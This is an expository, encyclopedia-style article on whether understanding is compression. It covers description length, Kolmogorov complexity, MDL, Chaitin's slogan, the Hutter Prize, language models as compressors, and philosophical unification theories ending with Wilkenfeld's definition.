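# Whether compression constitutes understanding

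## What compression and understanding mean in this dispute

The idea that understanding is a form of compression comes from information theory, and it has followers among mathematicians, AI researchers and some philosophers. They start from the fact that a good theory can replace a large table of observations with a handful of laws, because anyone who has the laws can work out the observations again. Critics accept this but dispute what follows from it. The question is whether one system understands a body of facts better than another if it can regenerate them from a much shorter description.

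*Understanding as Compression*, by the philosopher Wilkenfeld, gives an example that seems to support the view that compression constitutes understanding. Students cramming for a logic exam may memorise a derivation of De Morgan's laws (rules relating "and", "or" and "not") line by line, some twenty or thirty steps. Their teacher instead remembers some basic facts, rules and heuristics, and rebuilds the derivation from them when needed. Most people would say that the teacher understands the logic better, and the teacher also holds the shorter description. The dispute is about whether the teacher's better understanding is the same thing as having that shorter description.

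### Description length

Lossless compression rewrites data in fewer symbols while letting a reader recover the original exactly. It uses a code, a rule that gives every possible message its own string of bits (0s and 1s). The description length, or code length, of a message is the number of bits in its string.

Compression shortens data by exploiting its regularities. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the statistician Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. The third looks irregular but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, and a code designed for that imbalance shortens it to roughly 72% of its length.

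The length of a description depends on the code used to write it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently made the measure less arbitrary by using a general-purpose programming language as the code. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. Changing the language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program written in language A will run in language B if it is preceded by an interpreter for A, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the string. The constant hardly matters for a very long string, but for a short one it can be large enough that two languages rank two rival explanations in opposite orders.

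Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can find the shortest program for every string. Finding a short program for a string proves that the string's complexity is no higher than that program's length, but no general method can prove that the program is the shortest. Anyone measuring understanding this way must therefore use upper bounds or a less expressive code.

Most strings have no short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ᵐ⁺¹ descriptions of m bits or less, so a given code can shorten at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the strings by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is less than one string in a million. Substantial compression is therefore a sign that the data are special, provided that someone chose the code before seeing them. Someone who has already seen the data can always design a code that shortens them to a single "1", but the code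 then contains the data that the message leaves out.

### From probabilities to bits

A predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to what comes next; a language model is one example. If it gives an event probability p, about −log₂ p bits are enough to record that the event happened. To see why, picture the numbers from 0 to 1 as a line, and give each possible outcome a segment as long as its probability. Naming an outcome then comes down to picking out its segment in binary. Each binary digit halves the region that remains, so a segment of length 1/2 takes one digit, a segment of length 1/4 takes two, and a segment of length p takes about −log₂ p. Arithmetic coding applies this to whole sequences by subdividing the segment again at every symbol, and the total comes within about two bits of the ideal. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used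 it to turn language models into working compressors. Likely events get short codes and surprising events get long ones. (How far success on old data carries over to new data is a separate question.)

The receiver also needs the predictor to decode the message. A two-part code therefore sends a model M first and then the data D encoded using M, with total length L(M) + L(D|M). The second term is −log₂ of the probability that M assigns to D. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that minimizes this sum.

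Adding the two terms discourages overfitting. For n points on a graph, some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through all of them, which leaves no errors to record, but its coefficients take many bits to write down. A straight line takes few bits to describe but may leave large errors. The smallest total usually lies somewhere between the two. Grünwald points out that the model's probabilities determine the code for the data, but nothing comparable determines the code for the models, so the same hypothesis can be short in one code and long in another. Later versions of MDL are largely an attempt to fix this weakness.

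### A worked example

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a record of 1,000 tosses contains 900 heads and 100 tails. Written out at one bit per toss, the record takes 1,000 bits. A code that uses the true probabilities spends −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.152 bits on each head and −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.322 bits on each tail:

900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322 ≈ 469 bits.

The receiver must also learn the bias. The number of heads is one of 1,001 possible values, so stating it exactly takes log₂ 1001 ≈ 10 bits. About 5 bits are enough at the coarser precision that Grünwald recommends. The whole description therefore takes between 474 and 479 bits, less than half the original.

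Those bits do not record why the coin favours heads. The coin may be loaded, the person tossing it may have practised a trick, or a faulty sensor may be logging some tails as heads. Each explanation fits the same record and gives the same saving. An engineer who cut the coin open and found a lead insert could save at most the few bits that state the bias. The other 469 bits specify the order of the heads and tails, which the insert does not determine.

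The engineer's knowledge would save bits on different data, such as a record that continues after someone removes the insert. A defender of compression can therefore fairly reply that the example is too small, and that causal knowledge saves more bits than it takes to describe once the data include changes to the cause. But a defender who says this also concedes that description length is relative to a body of data, and that a short description of one record may leave out most of what a person would want to understand about the thing that produced it.

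### Three things that can be short

When people say that a system compresses well, they may mean that the encoded data are short, that the model is short, or that the system physically stores very little. These measures can differ greatly for language models, and which of two models compresses better can depend on whether their own size is counted. Delétang and colleagues encoded the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The encoded text was 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the standard file compressor gzip. When they added Chinchilla's parameters at two bytes each, the total rose to 14,008%, about 140 times the size of the text. A small network of 3.2 million parameters, which they had trained on the first tenth of the same text, compressed it to 17.0%, or 17.7%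 with its parameters included. They estimated that a model of Chinchilla's kind would need to compress terabytes of data before the space it saved made up for the size of its parameters.

Chinchilla's shortest description may be shorter than its stored size of 140 gigabytes. Stored size is only one way to measure L(M), and perhaps a poor one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the relation between a neural network's parameter count and its effective complexity is unclear.

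In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found much shorter descriptions of a network by recording how to train it instead of recording its parameters. A "student" network proposes training samples using a random seed that the sender and receiver share. A stronger "teacher" network selects among them, and the description records only which proposals the teacher accepted. A receiver with the same starting network, the same seed and the list of selections can repeat the training and get an identical student. The list is short because it needs bits only where teacher and student disagree. Among networks with equal predictive loss, the larger ones had shorter descriptions, even as the parameter count grew a hundredfold.

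So a model can have a short description and still take up a lot of disk space. But the description can't be used to make predictions until it is unpacked into a network, which takes about as much computation as ordinary training. Someone who thinks that understanding requires a compact representation *in use* would not count this description as one.

Many evaluations avoid the issue by reporting only the length of the encoded data. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), for example, scores language models by ideal code length and explicitly leaves out the bits needed to store their parameters. This is reasonable for ranking predictors but incomplete as evidence about understanding, because L(D|M) alone does not show whether a system has found a regularity or had already stored the text.

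### Three kinds of understanding

"Understanding" is just as ambiguous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* separates linguistic understanding (competence with words and their meanings) from understanding a subject matter and from understanding why something happened.

Knowledge of a language helps compress text written in it. Most sequences of words are not English sentences, and Grünwald notes that a description of English grammar lets one encode English text in far fewer bits. But a person can follow every sentence in a book about the tides without understanding tides. A system that compresses the book may save bits by using grammar, facts about tides, or both, and the total number of bits does not show which. Wilkenfeld sets languages aside as a possible special case.

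The compression idea looks most natural when applied to understanding a subject matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives quantum mechanics and the US Civil War as examples, and describes understanding them as grasping how their parts connect. If a few connections are enough to recover many facts, someone who grasps those connections doesn't need to store each fact separately.

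Single events are harder to explain if understanding is compression. When a house burns down because of faulty wiring, there is one fact and one cause, and very little to compress. Wilkenfeld gives a similar example, in which his six-year-old daughter understands why he came home late when he tells her that a meeting ran long. He answers that his account only compares how well people understand. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can generate much more from the same sentence, and so understands his lateness better. That seems right about the spouse, but it is less clear that the daughter's modest understanding consists in compressing anything.

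In all of these cases it matters what is being understood. The target domain is the part of the world, or the subject matter, that someone is trying to understand, as opposed to the notation that records it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this distinction from the philosopher John Greco and illustrates it with a map of Midtown Manhattan. People normally use the map to understand how the streets are laid out, but they could also study its colours and fonts to learn about the map itself. Compression can use patterns in either the domain or the notation. A program might shorten a table of planetary positions by using regularities in how planets move, or by using the fact that the same column headings recur on every page.

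### The claims under comparison

The identity claim is that understanding something and compressing information about it are the same thing. Chaitin, in *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*, asserts it for both mathematics and physics, and *Luckiness and Regret in Minimum Description Length Inference* (2011) traces MDL to the intuition that one can define understanding data as being able to compress them. Grünwald's tutorial is more careful and refers only to how much one has *learned about the data*. The identity claim is strong enough that one clear case of compression without understanding, or of understanding without compression, would refute it.

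Wilkenfeld defends a restricted version, in which understanding is compression of a kind that is useful to a person. On his account, one person understands a thing better than another in a given context to the extent that she can generate more of the relevant kind of information about it from an accurate, shorter representation. Shorthand for a run of similar symbols in a proof does not normally count, because hardly anyone could rebuild the proof from it. The difficulty is specifying which compressions qualify without defining them as those that involve understanding.

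On the by-product view, understanding makes compression possible but is not identical to it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that to understand a domain is to have a mental model of how its parts relate. Someone with such a model need not separately store what they can predict from it, so compression follows as the "representational shadow" of understanding. Compression is then good but fallible evidence of understanding. Counterexamples to the identity claim don't undermine this view, but its defenders have to explain what having a mental model involves beyond the ability to compress. The view is closer to Wilkenfeld's than the slogans suggest, because Queloz and Beckmann's own definition requires a model that helps its owner predict and compress data about the domain. The difference is that Wilkenfeld identifies understanding with the short representation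 together with the ability to unpack it, while Queloz and Beckmann identify it with having the model that makes compression possible.

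## The view that to understand is to compress

The identity claim began as an answer to the question of what a law of nature adds to the facts it covers. In the *Discourse on Metaphysics* of 1686, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined someone jotting down points at random on a sheet of paper. He wrote that for any such points, some geometric line follows a single rule and passes through them all in the order they were drawn. Since some rule fits any set of facts, fitting a rule isn't enough to make facts lawful. Leibniz added that when a rule is extremely complex, whatever conforms to it passes for irregular.

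The complicated rule is no shorter than the data it describes. To draw a line through n points in order, let one polynomial give the pen's horizontal position at each moment and another its vertical position. Each polynomial has n coefficients, so the rule contains 2n numbers, as many as the coordinates of the points. But if 1,000 points lie on a circle, three numbers fix the circle and one more per point gives its place on it, for a total of 1,003 numbers instead of 2,000. The circle is a real regularity in the data because stating it takes fewer numbers than it saves.

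### Chaitin's programs

Chaitin had long been working on a similar idea when he came across Leibniz's passage through a 1932 book by the mathematician Hermann Weyl. His own version, which he described for a general audience in *The Limits of Reason* (Chaitin, 2006), replaces Leibniz's lines with computer programs.

On this account, a scientific theory is a program that outputs the observations. Every finite set of observations has at least one such program, because a program can simply print the data. That program is about as long as the data, and Chaitin calls a theory of that size worthless, since even the most random data have one. The best theory is the shortest program that produces the data, which is how he reads Occam's razor. If no program is substantially shorter than the data, the data have no theory and nobody can comprehend them. He concludes that "comprehension is compression",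 and that the simpler the theory, the better one understands.

He applies the same reasoning to mathematics, with axioms as the program and theorems as the output. Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, takes the slogan to mean explaining many facts with few theoretical assumptions.

The final step is questionable. Leibniz's points show that a law must be shorter than its data, but the identity claim needs shortness to be sufficient as well as necessary. Many methods shorten a record without revealing anything about its subject, such as the shorthand of the stenographer whom Queloz and Beckmann imagine copying out an astronomer's catalogue. A defender can answer that shorthand leaves most of the possible compression undone, and that the shortest program for a long enough catalogue would have to contain the laws of planetary motion. That is plausible, but it turns the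 claim into one about an ideal compressor, which nobody can build or recognise because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The claim would then imply little about a system that merely compresses better than its rivals.

### Facts with no shorter description

Chaitin accepts that, on his view, some mathematical facts are beyond comprehension. His example is a number he calls omega, the probability that a program eventually halts if each of its bits is chosen by a coin flip. On a toy computer where only the programs 110, 11100 and 11110 halt, omega is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32, or 0.0011 in binary.

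On a general-purpose computer, omega has a definite value, but no short program can print many of its digits. Someone who had the first N binary digits could run all possible programs side by side and, whenever one halted, add its probability to a running total. Once the total reached the value given by those N digits, any program of N bits or fewer that was still running would never halt, because halting would push the total too high. The N digits therefore determine which programs of up to N bits halt. If a much shorter program could print them, it could then list everything that programs of its own length can print, and print something not on that list, which is a contradiction.

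The same limit applies to a set of axioms, which can determine only about as many digits of omega as the axioms contain bits. Chaitin calls the rest "true for no reason", and a mathematician who wants to use them has to assume them.

The example illustrates the slogan but also poses a problem for it. The digits of omega have no short description, yet the argument that they have none fits in a paragraph, and a person who follows it understands something about omega that they would not learn from a list of its digits. Chaitin could reply that the argument compresses other facts, about programs and what they can compute, and leaves the digits as incomprehensible as before. That seems right, but then how well someone understands omega depends on which facts about it one chooses to compress.

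Scholars disagree about how much of this Leibniz anticipated. According to Chaitin, he had all the key elements (binary notation, a calculating machine, thoughts about complexity and randomness) and "just never connected them". Arthur (2021), in *Leibniz as a precursor to Chaitin's Algorithmic Information Theory*, critically examines the claims that Leibniz anticipated the computer program, the measure of complexity and the idea of irreducible facts. The two conflict on irreducible facts, since Leibniz held that everything true is true for a reason and Chaitin himself presents omega as a counterexample to that principle. Leibniz's passage about the points also gives no way to measure how complex a rule is, which the later theory does.

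### Text compression as a test for AI

The claim reached AI through the computer scientist Matt Mahoney's 1999 proposal to test machines by how well they compress text. Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* gives the fullest argument. It connects compression to Alan Turing's imitation game, where a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

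Mahoney starts from the fact that people find some strings of words much more likely than others. Someone who hears an unclear recording will settle on "recognize speech" rather than "reckon eyes peach", though the two sound alike. Let P(s) be the probability that a person would produce the string s. A machine that could compute P for every string could also compute the probability of an answer a to a question q:

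P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q).

A machine that knew P, the probability distribution of human text, could draw its answers in Turing's test from P. A person's answers follow the same distribution, so the judge could not tell the machine from the person. The machine could also compress human text as far as anyone can, by giving each string s a code of −log₂ P(s) bits. Mahoney infers that ideal text compression is as hard as passing Turing's test.

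One objection is that people understand text but are very bad at compressing it. Mahoney replies that people can do the hard part, judging what is likely, but fail at a part that is easy for computers, reproducing the same probabilities exactly. A decoder needs exactly the probabilities the encoder used, and two people, or one person on two different days, won't produce identical ones. This is a good reply, and it explains why the claim that understanding is compression is usually about a system's predictions rather than any files it produces.

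The argument is weaker for machines that only approximate P. It shows that a perfect model of human text would answer as people do, but not that a model 1% closer to perfect would answer 1% better. Code length is an average over everything in the text, including spelling, stock phrases and page layout, so the remaining errors could be mostly in answers to the questions a judge would ask.

### The Hutter Prize

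In 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter began offering a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. He had proved that an ideally rational agent in an unknown computable environment should act as if the shortest program consistent with its observations were generating that environment. The prize's organisers claim more loosely that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently, and they say that an agent also needs goals and a way to choose actions. James Bowery, a supporter who first suggested Wikipedia as the test text, goes further and has described the contest as one in "knowledge comprehension". *Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix wins €5187 Hutter Prize Award!* (Bowery, 2023) quotes Chaitin's slogan in support.

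The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a page of questions and answers, argues for a link between compression and understanding using a passage about web documents with twelve words removed. A reader with no English can guess that two of the gaps before "documents" are "HTML" and "XML", because those words appear next to "documents" earlier on. Filling another gap with "two" requires counting the items in a list that follows. Only someone who knows markup languages is likely to supply "SGML". The organisers conclude that a program that restores text as well as a person can should be credited with the same understanding.

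The example partly supports them, since knowledge fills gaps that pattern matching can't. But it also shows that some gaps can be filled without knowing anything about the subject.

Entrants to the Hutter Prize must compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 English Wikipedia dump, without losing a character. Their score is the size of the compressor plus the size of a self-extracting archive, which contains both the compressed text and the program that unpacks it. The programs must run on a single processor core without a graphics chip, use less than 10 gigabytes of memory and finish in roughly 50 hours. *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists the record as 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix and received €7,950. A new winner has to improve on it by at least 1%.

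Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* is a parallel ranking on the same file that allows any hardware and counts the size of the decompressor but not the compressor. In March 2026 the leader was nncp, a program built on a Transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models), at 107,261,318 bytes. In September tufazip reached 105,388,353 bytes, which He (2026) reports in *tufazip* as the best result for a program whose only predictor is a neural network. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that a dozen hybrid programs could beat it by late November.

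That score equals 0.84 bits per byte. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English texts and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. Mahoney's estimate is about 1. Compressors are therefore within the human range, though the comparison is loose because about a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and markup, which are easier to predict than prose. At Shannon's lowest figure, a person's predictions would shrink the file to 75 megabytes.

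It is unclear how the last few million bytes of progress relate to understanding. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the programs are learning syntax, semantics or just formatting, and suspects that recent entries overfit to the contest's one file, enwik9. The prize's organisers expect the largest gains to come from programs that learn rules from the text, which should then compress other texts well too. That prediction can be tested, but not by a score on enwik9. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* adds that twenty years of the contest have had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, whose progress came from models far too large to enter.

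### The detective story and other recent arguments

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later drew an argument from those larger models. He describes text as a projection of the world, because people write about events and their words carry traces of them. He concludes that a system that predicts the words well enough must work out what lies behind them. His example, as Queloz and Beckmann report it, is a detective story in which the detective is about to name the culprit. A system that has learned only that butlers are often guilty will predict the name badly, because predicting it well requires keeping track of who was where, who lied and who had a motive.

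In a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, Sutskever gave a more formal reason to expect compression to produce useful knowledge. Compressing two bodies of data, X and Y, together with a good compressor takes no more bits than compressing them separately would, apart from a small constant, and it takes fewer if the compressor can use patterns in one to shorten the other. The number of bits saved measures how much X and Y have in common. If X is a vast amount of text and Y is a task, a system that compresses X well enough has found whatever in X can help with Y.

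The detective story makes a persuasive case that predicting the culprit's name takes understanding, but a much weaker case that compressing the whole novel does. Suppose the novel has 500,000 characters and compresses to one bit per character, or 500,000 bits in total. If there are eight equally likely suspects, a predictor that can identify the culprit saves only three bits on the name. One that can't could easily make up the difference by predicting punctuation slightly better. Sutskever's supporters can answer that the same ability helps on thousands of other pages, wherever characters act on what they know and want, and that the small savings add up over millions of training books. Even so, the argument infers understanding from very good prediction, and that inference would hold even if the two were different things, so it only indirectly supports the claim that to understand is to compress.

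Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, focuses on how fast a description is shrinking rather than how short it is. In his theory of compression progress, a learning system receives an internal reward equal to the number of bits that an improvement to its compressor saves in encoding past observations. If a new idea cuts the code for those observations from 1,000 bits to 900, the reward is 100. The system gets no reward for random noise, which it cannot compress, or for a pattern it has already mastered. The theory gives a natural account of *coming* to understand, and of why a puzzle is interesting before one solves it and dull afterwards. But it gives no further reason to think that the resulting understanding is nothing more than a short code.

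More recent AI papers make the claim without such qualifications. In a 2025 paper that Queloz and Beckmann quote, Zhang and Liu write that "to understand is to compress". Queloz and Beckmann also place a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues in the tradition that treats compression as the computational side of understanding.

### Evidence from language models

If the claim is right, models that people credit with more understanding should also compress better. In 2023 Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of ImageNet photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. It compressed speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures don't include the size of the model.

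The result is impressive engineering, but it fits oddly with the claim that understanding is compression. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, as do successive moments of a recording, and a system that is good at continuing sequences can exploit this without recognising what a photograph shows. Either Chinchilla understood recorded speech better than software designed for sound did, or beating a specialist compressor is not enough for understanding. Delétang and colleagues also used gzip to generate data. Any compressor can be used to predict, because the continuation that adds the fewest bits can be taken as the most likely. Anyone who equates understanding with compression should therefore accept that gzip has a slight understanding of English.

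*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared how well many language models compressed collections of text with their average benchmark scores, which it used as a stand-in for intelligence. Models that compressed better scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear. This is the best statistical evidence for a link between compression and intelligence, and it justifies using code length as a quick check on a model's general ability.

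The correlation between language models' compression and their test scores is limited evidence about understanding, for two reasons. First, models with more parameters and more training data tend to improve at both prediction and tests, so the correlation would appear whether compression *is* ability or is only another effect of what produces ability. Second, the comparison covers one family of systems, so it gives no reason to expect fx2-cmix, which compresses Wikipedia extremely well for its size, to do well on an exam.

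The texts used in early tests might also have been in the models' training data. To avoid this, Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3 on text written about a year after their release. One sample was a megabyte of news articles from 2026, and another was a papal encyclical of May 2026. He also included *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's 1939 novel, for its peculiar and dense language. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models in bits per byte, where uncompressed text takes 8.

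| Compressor | 2026 news | 2026 encyclical | *Finnegans Wake* | 2026 news, with model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 | 3.03 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 | 4,801 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 | 112,001 |

The models could not have stored the articles or the encyclical, so they must have learned regularities that carried over to new text. Larger models did better on every sample. Joyce's prose took about three times as many bits to encode as the news, even though the book had been available for decades, which suggests that the models relied far more on ordinary English than on memory of particular books. As with the book about the tides, the totals don't show how much of the compression came from knowledge of the world and how much from knowledge of English.

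### Whether the size of the model counts

In the table's last column, Greene also counts the models' weights, at one byte per parameter, which reverses the ranking. The better a model predicts the news, the longer the complete description. With the smallest model included, a megabyte of news takes up about 600 megabytes.

Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes likewise dwarf the single gigabyte of enwik9. A model pays for itself when the data are long enough that

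length of data > size of model ÷ saving per byte of data.

Greene's smallest model saves about 1.67 bits per byte compared with zstd, so it makes up for its own 600 megabytes after compressing 2.88 gigabytes of similar text. Chinchilla saves 0.24 bytes per byte of Wikipedia compared with gzip, so it would need to compress about 580 gigabytes of text to overtake gzip. When both compressors are good, it can take far more text to make up for a difference in size. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model a terabyte larger than another, and better by 0.01 bits per byte, makes up for its extra size after about 800 terabytes.

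*Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) notes that researchers disagree about whether to count a model's parameters as part of the compressed size. The argument for leaving them out is that a language model is a general tool. People use one model on a practically unlimited amount of text, so the model's size per byte of text becomes negligible, as Huang and colleagues point out.

The argument for counting the model's bits is the one Chaitin began with. If they don't count, a decompressor can contain all of enwik9. The prize's organisers explain that each bit of the model must count as exactly one bit. If it counted as half a bit, moving any incompressible data into the model would give the smallest total. Counting it as two bits would penalise models that capture real patterns.

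So the argument and the evidence concern different quantities. Chaitin's argument is about the total length, L(M) + L(D|M), because only the total distinguishes a law from a list. The correlation that Huang and colleagues found involves only L(D|M).

Testing on future text, as Greene did, is another way to stop a model from storing the answers. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes a contest in which programs would predict the next month's or year's edits to Wikipedia within a fixed computing budget. This is a sensible way to compare large models. But the contest would rely on new data to prevent memorization and would not count the length of the theory, so success would show that a program predicts well, whether or not its theory is short.

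### Sending the learner instead of the model

Defenders of the total have a better reply, that nobody needs to transmit the weights. A short description of an untrained network gives its layout, the learning rule, and a seed for its starting weights. The sender and receiver can both begin with that network and train it identically as the data arrive, a method called prequential coding.

The sender uses the current network to predict the first piece of data and encodes it, at a high cost since the network knows nothing yet. The receiver, who has an identical network, decodes the piece. Both then train on it in exactly the same way, which leaves them with identical networks again, and go on to the second piece. By the end the receiver has all the data and a fully trained network, though the sender never transmitted a weight. The length of the description is the learning program plus the sum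 of the costs along the way:

L = L(program) + Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the network gives to each piece after training on the earlier ones.

The biased coin that landed heads 900 times in 1,000 shows that this accounting is fair. Suppose the learner estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2). The estimate starts at one half, so the first toss takes a full bit to encode, and then moves towards 0.9. The whole record takes log₂ 1001 + log₂ C(1000, 100) bits, or about 474, where C(1000, 100) is the number of ways to place 100 tails among 1,000 tosses. Someone who knew the bias from the start would need 469. The learner uses the five extra bits because it has to learn the bias, and a two-part code needs the same number to state it.

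For a neural network, the sum corresponds to the area under the curve of its prediction error during training. A network that learns quickly gets a shorter code than one that reaches the same final accuracy slowly. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) treats training a language model as compressing its training data in this sense, and connects this view with the finding that larger models tend to perform better than smaller ones even when their final errors are equal.

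Tufazip uses this method. Its network has 163 million parameters, which at two bytes each would fill 326 megabytes, three times the size of the entire entry. Tufazip avoids storing them by having the decoder repeat the training. The archive does include a smaller pretrained network as a starting point, compressed to 4.33 megabytes, because it saves more space than it takes up. The contest entry *cmix-obias* also includes 23,002 bytes of pretrained weights. The rules allow such prior knowledge as long as it counts toward the entry's size.

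This removes the simplest objection to treating neural networks as compressors, that their parameters take up more space than their data. Memorising also doesn't help in prequential coding unless the same material comes up again, because the network has to predict each piece before seeing it.

This does not justify the figures for models that were trained beforehand. A receiver who wants to rebuild Chinchilla needs the text that Chinchilla learned from, so the sender has to encode that text too. The description may well be short for the whole training collection, but Delétang and colleagues compressed only a gigabyte of Wikipedia. Chinchilla's score on Wikipedia still measures how well a model already trained on a great deal of text predicts one more file.

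The method also gives almost no weight to computation. Downing reports that Tufazip takes about a week on two high-end graphics chips to compress the file and another week to restore it, and none of that time counts towards its score. Hutter's contest limits running time instead of adding it to the score, because the standard theoretical adjustment, one bit for each doubling of the running time, would add only 21 bits more for a program that ran for 30 days than for one that ran for a second. Chaitin disregards running time altogether. Zenil (2019), though sympathetic to Chaitin's view, disagrees in *Compression is Comprehension, and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Digital Computation*. He expects a scientific model to produce its result faster than the phenomenon itself unfolds, a condition that many very short programs would fail.

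Prequential coding produces a short description of the *text*, consisting of a small program and a long list of corrections to the program's guesses. In tufazip, the corrections take up nearly all of the 105 megabytes. They record whatever the network failed to predict, including the parts of Wikipedia that have no pattern to find. The archive has no separate record of what the network learned that someone could read or measure. Kepler's laws, the usual example of understanding as compression, are a compact statement that an astronomer can write down and apply to a new planet. A network trained this way may be just as useful on new text, but the archive's small size does not mean that the network contains such a statement.

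## The view that understanding is compression useful to a person

Wilkenfeld's account of understanding requires a short description that a person can unpack in their own mind. This excludes Tufazip's archive, which shrinks a billion bytes of Wikipedia to about a tenth of their size, because nobody could recite a sentence from it. Wilkenfeld developed his account from an older debate about scientific explanation, in which several philosophers had argued that science makes the world intelligible by deriving more from less.

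### Unification theories

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asks why the kinetic theory of gases helps anyone understand gases. The theory treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics, and from this one can derive the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If the theory did only that, Friedman argues, it would replace one brute fact with another. But it also yields Graham's law, about how fast gases diffuse, and the amounts of heat needed to warm them, so one unexplained fact replaces three. The laws of mechanics also apply to planets and falling bodies. Friedman concludes that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts people must simply accept, even if the remaining facts are as strange as those of quantum mechanics.

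Facts are hard to count, because anyone can turn four laws into one by joining them with "and". Friedman therefore counted a statement as a single law only if it can't be split into parts that scientists could have separate grounds for accepting. The philosopher Philip Kitcher soon found a flaw in this, which *Unification and Explanation* (Schurz, 2014) explains. Suppose a theory has two axioms, each acceptable without the other. Both axioms are among the theory's consequences and already imply all the rest, so by Friedman's count the theory doesn't reduce the number of laws.

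Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. Geneticists, for example, work out how traits pass down a family by assigning genes to its members, stating which traits each combination of genes produces, and calculating the expected proportions. The same pattern works for fruit flies and maize. On Kitcher's view, the best system of beliefs derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, provided the patterns are strict enough that they can't be used to derive just anything. This explains why some students can state Newton's laws but can't do the exercises at the end of the chapter, since they haven't learned the patterns of argument that use those laws.

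Kitcher's measure has a loophole, however. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, shows that one can replace any of Kitcher's patterns with one that derives each conclusion from itself, and score just as well. In the terms of a two-part code, Kitcher counts the model and leaves out the data that have to accompany it. (Gijsbers also objects that unification can't explain why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse.)

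Schurz and the philosopher Karel Lambert closed the loophole by counting both. In their system, adding a hypothesis to one's basic beliefs counts as a loss that grows with the hypothesis's complexity, and explaining an observation counts as a gain. A new law is a net loss if it explains only one observation and becomes a net gain once it explains enough of them. "Whatever God wants, happens" fails this test because each fact it explains needs a further hypothesis that God wanted it. Their system is very close to MDL, although it ranks changes in belief without giving the losses numerical values.

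They also make understanding depend on what a person already believes. Schurz imagines asking why Peter has just flown past a third-floor window. The answer that he was passing the fifth floor a second earlier gives a cause and allows a prediction, but it is as puzzling as the original fact. The answer that the fire brigade is testing a jumping sheet fits with what the listener already accepts.

### Wilkenfeld's definition

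Wilkenfeld agrees with the unification theorists that understanding means getting more out of less. Unlike Friedman and Kitcher, he measures mental representations, which need not be arguments, and asks what a particular person can do with them. He can therefore hold that a very economical logical notation may be harder to understand than a longer one.

His definition compares two people thinking about the same object in the same context. One understands it better to the extent that she has a representation, and a process for unpacking it, that can produce more information of a kind that is useful in that context. The representation must be accurate and have a shorter description length. She must also have some idea of which information is relevant, because someone who produces many facts but can't tell which ones matter doesn't understand better than someone more selective.

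The definition has no threshold for understanding something outright. Wilkenfeld treats "she understands logic" as shorthand for a comparison whose standard depends on context. The comparison is easy when one person produces more from an equally short representation, or the same amount from a shorter one. It is harder when an expert both stores more and produces more. Wilkenfeld refers to the ratio of stored information to producible information, but a beginner can do better than an expert on that measure. Suppose a beginner's only rule takes 10 bits and yields 200 bits of useful information, while an expert's theory takes 1,000 bits and yields 15,000. The beginner gets 20 bits for each bit stored and the expert gets 15, yet the expert surely understands more. Wilkenfeld doesn't supply the method the account needs for weighing output against length.

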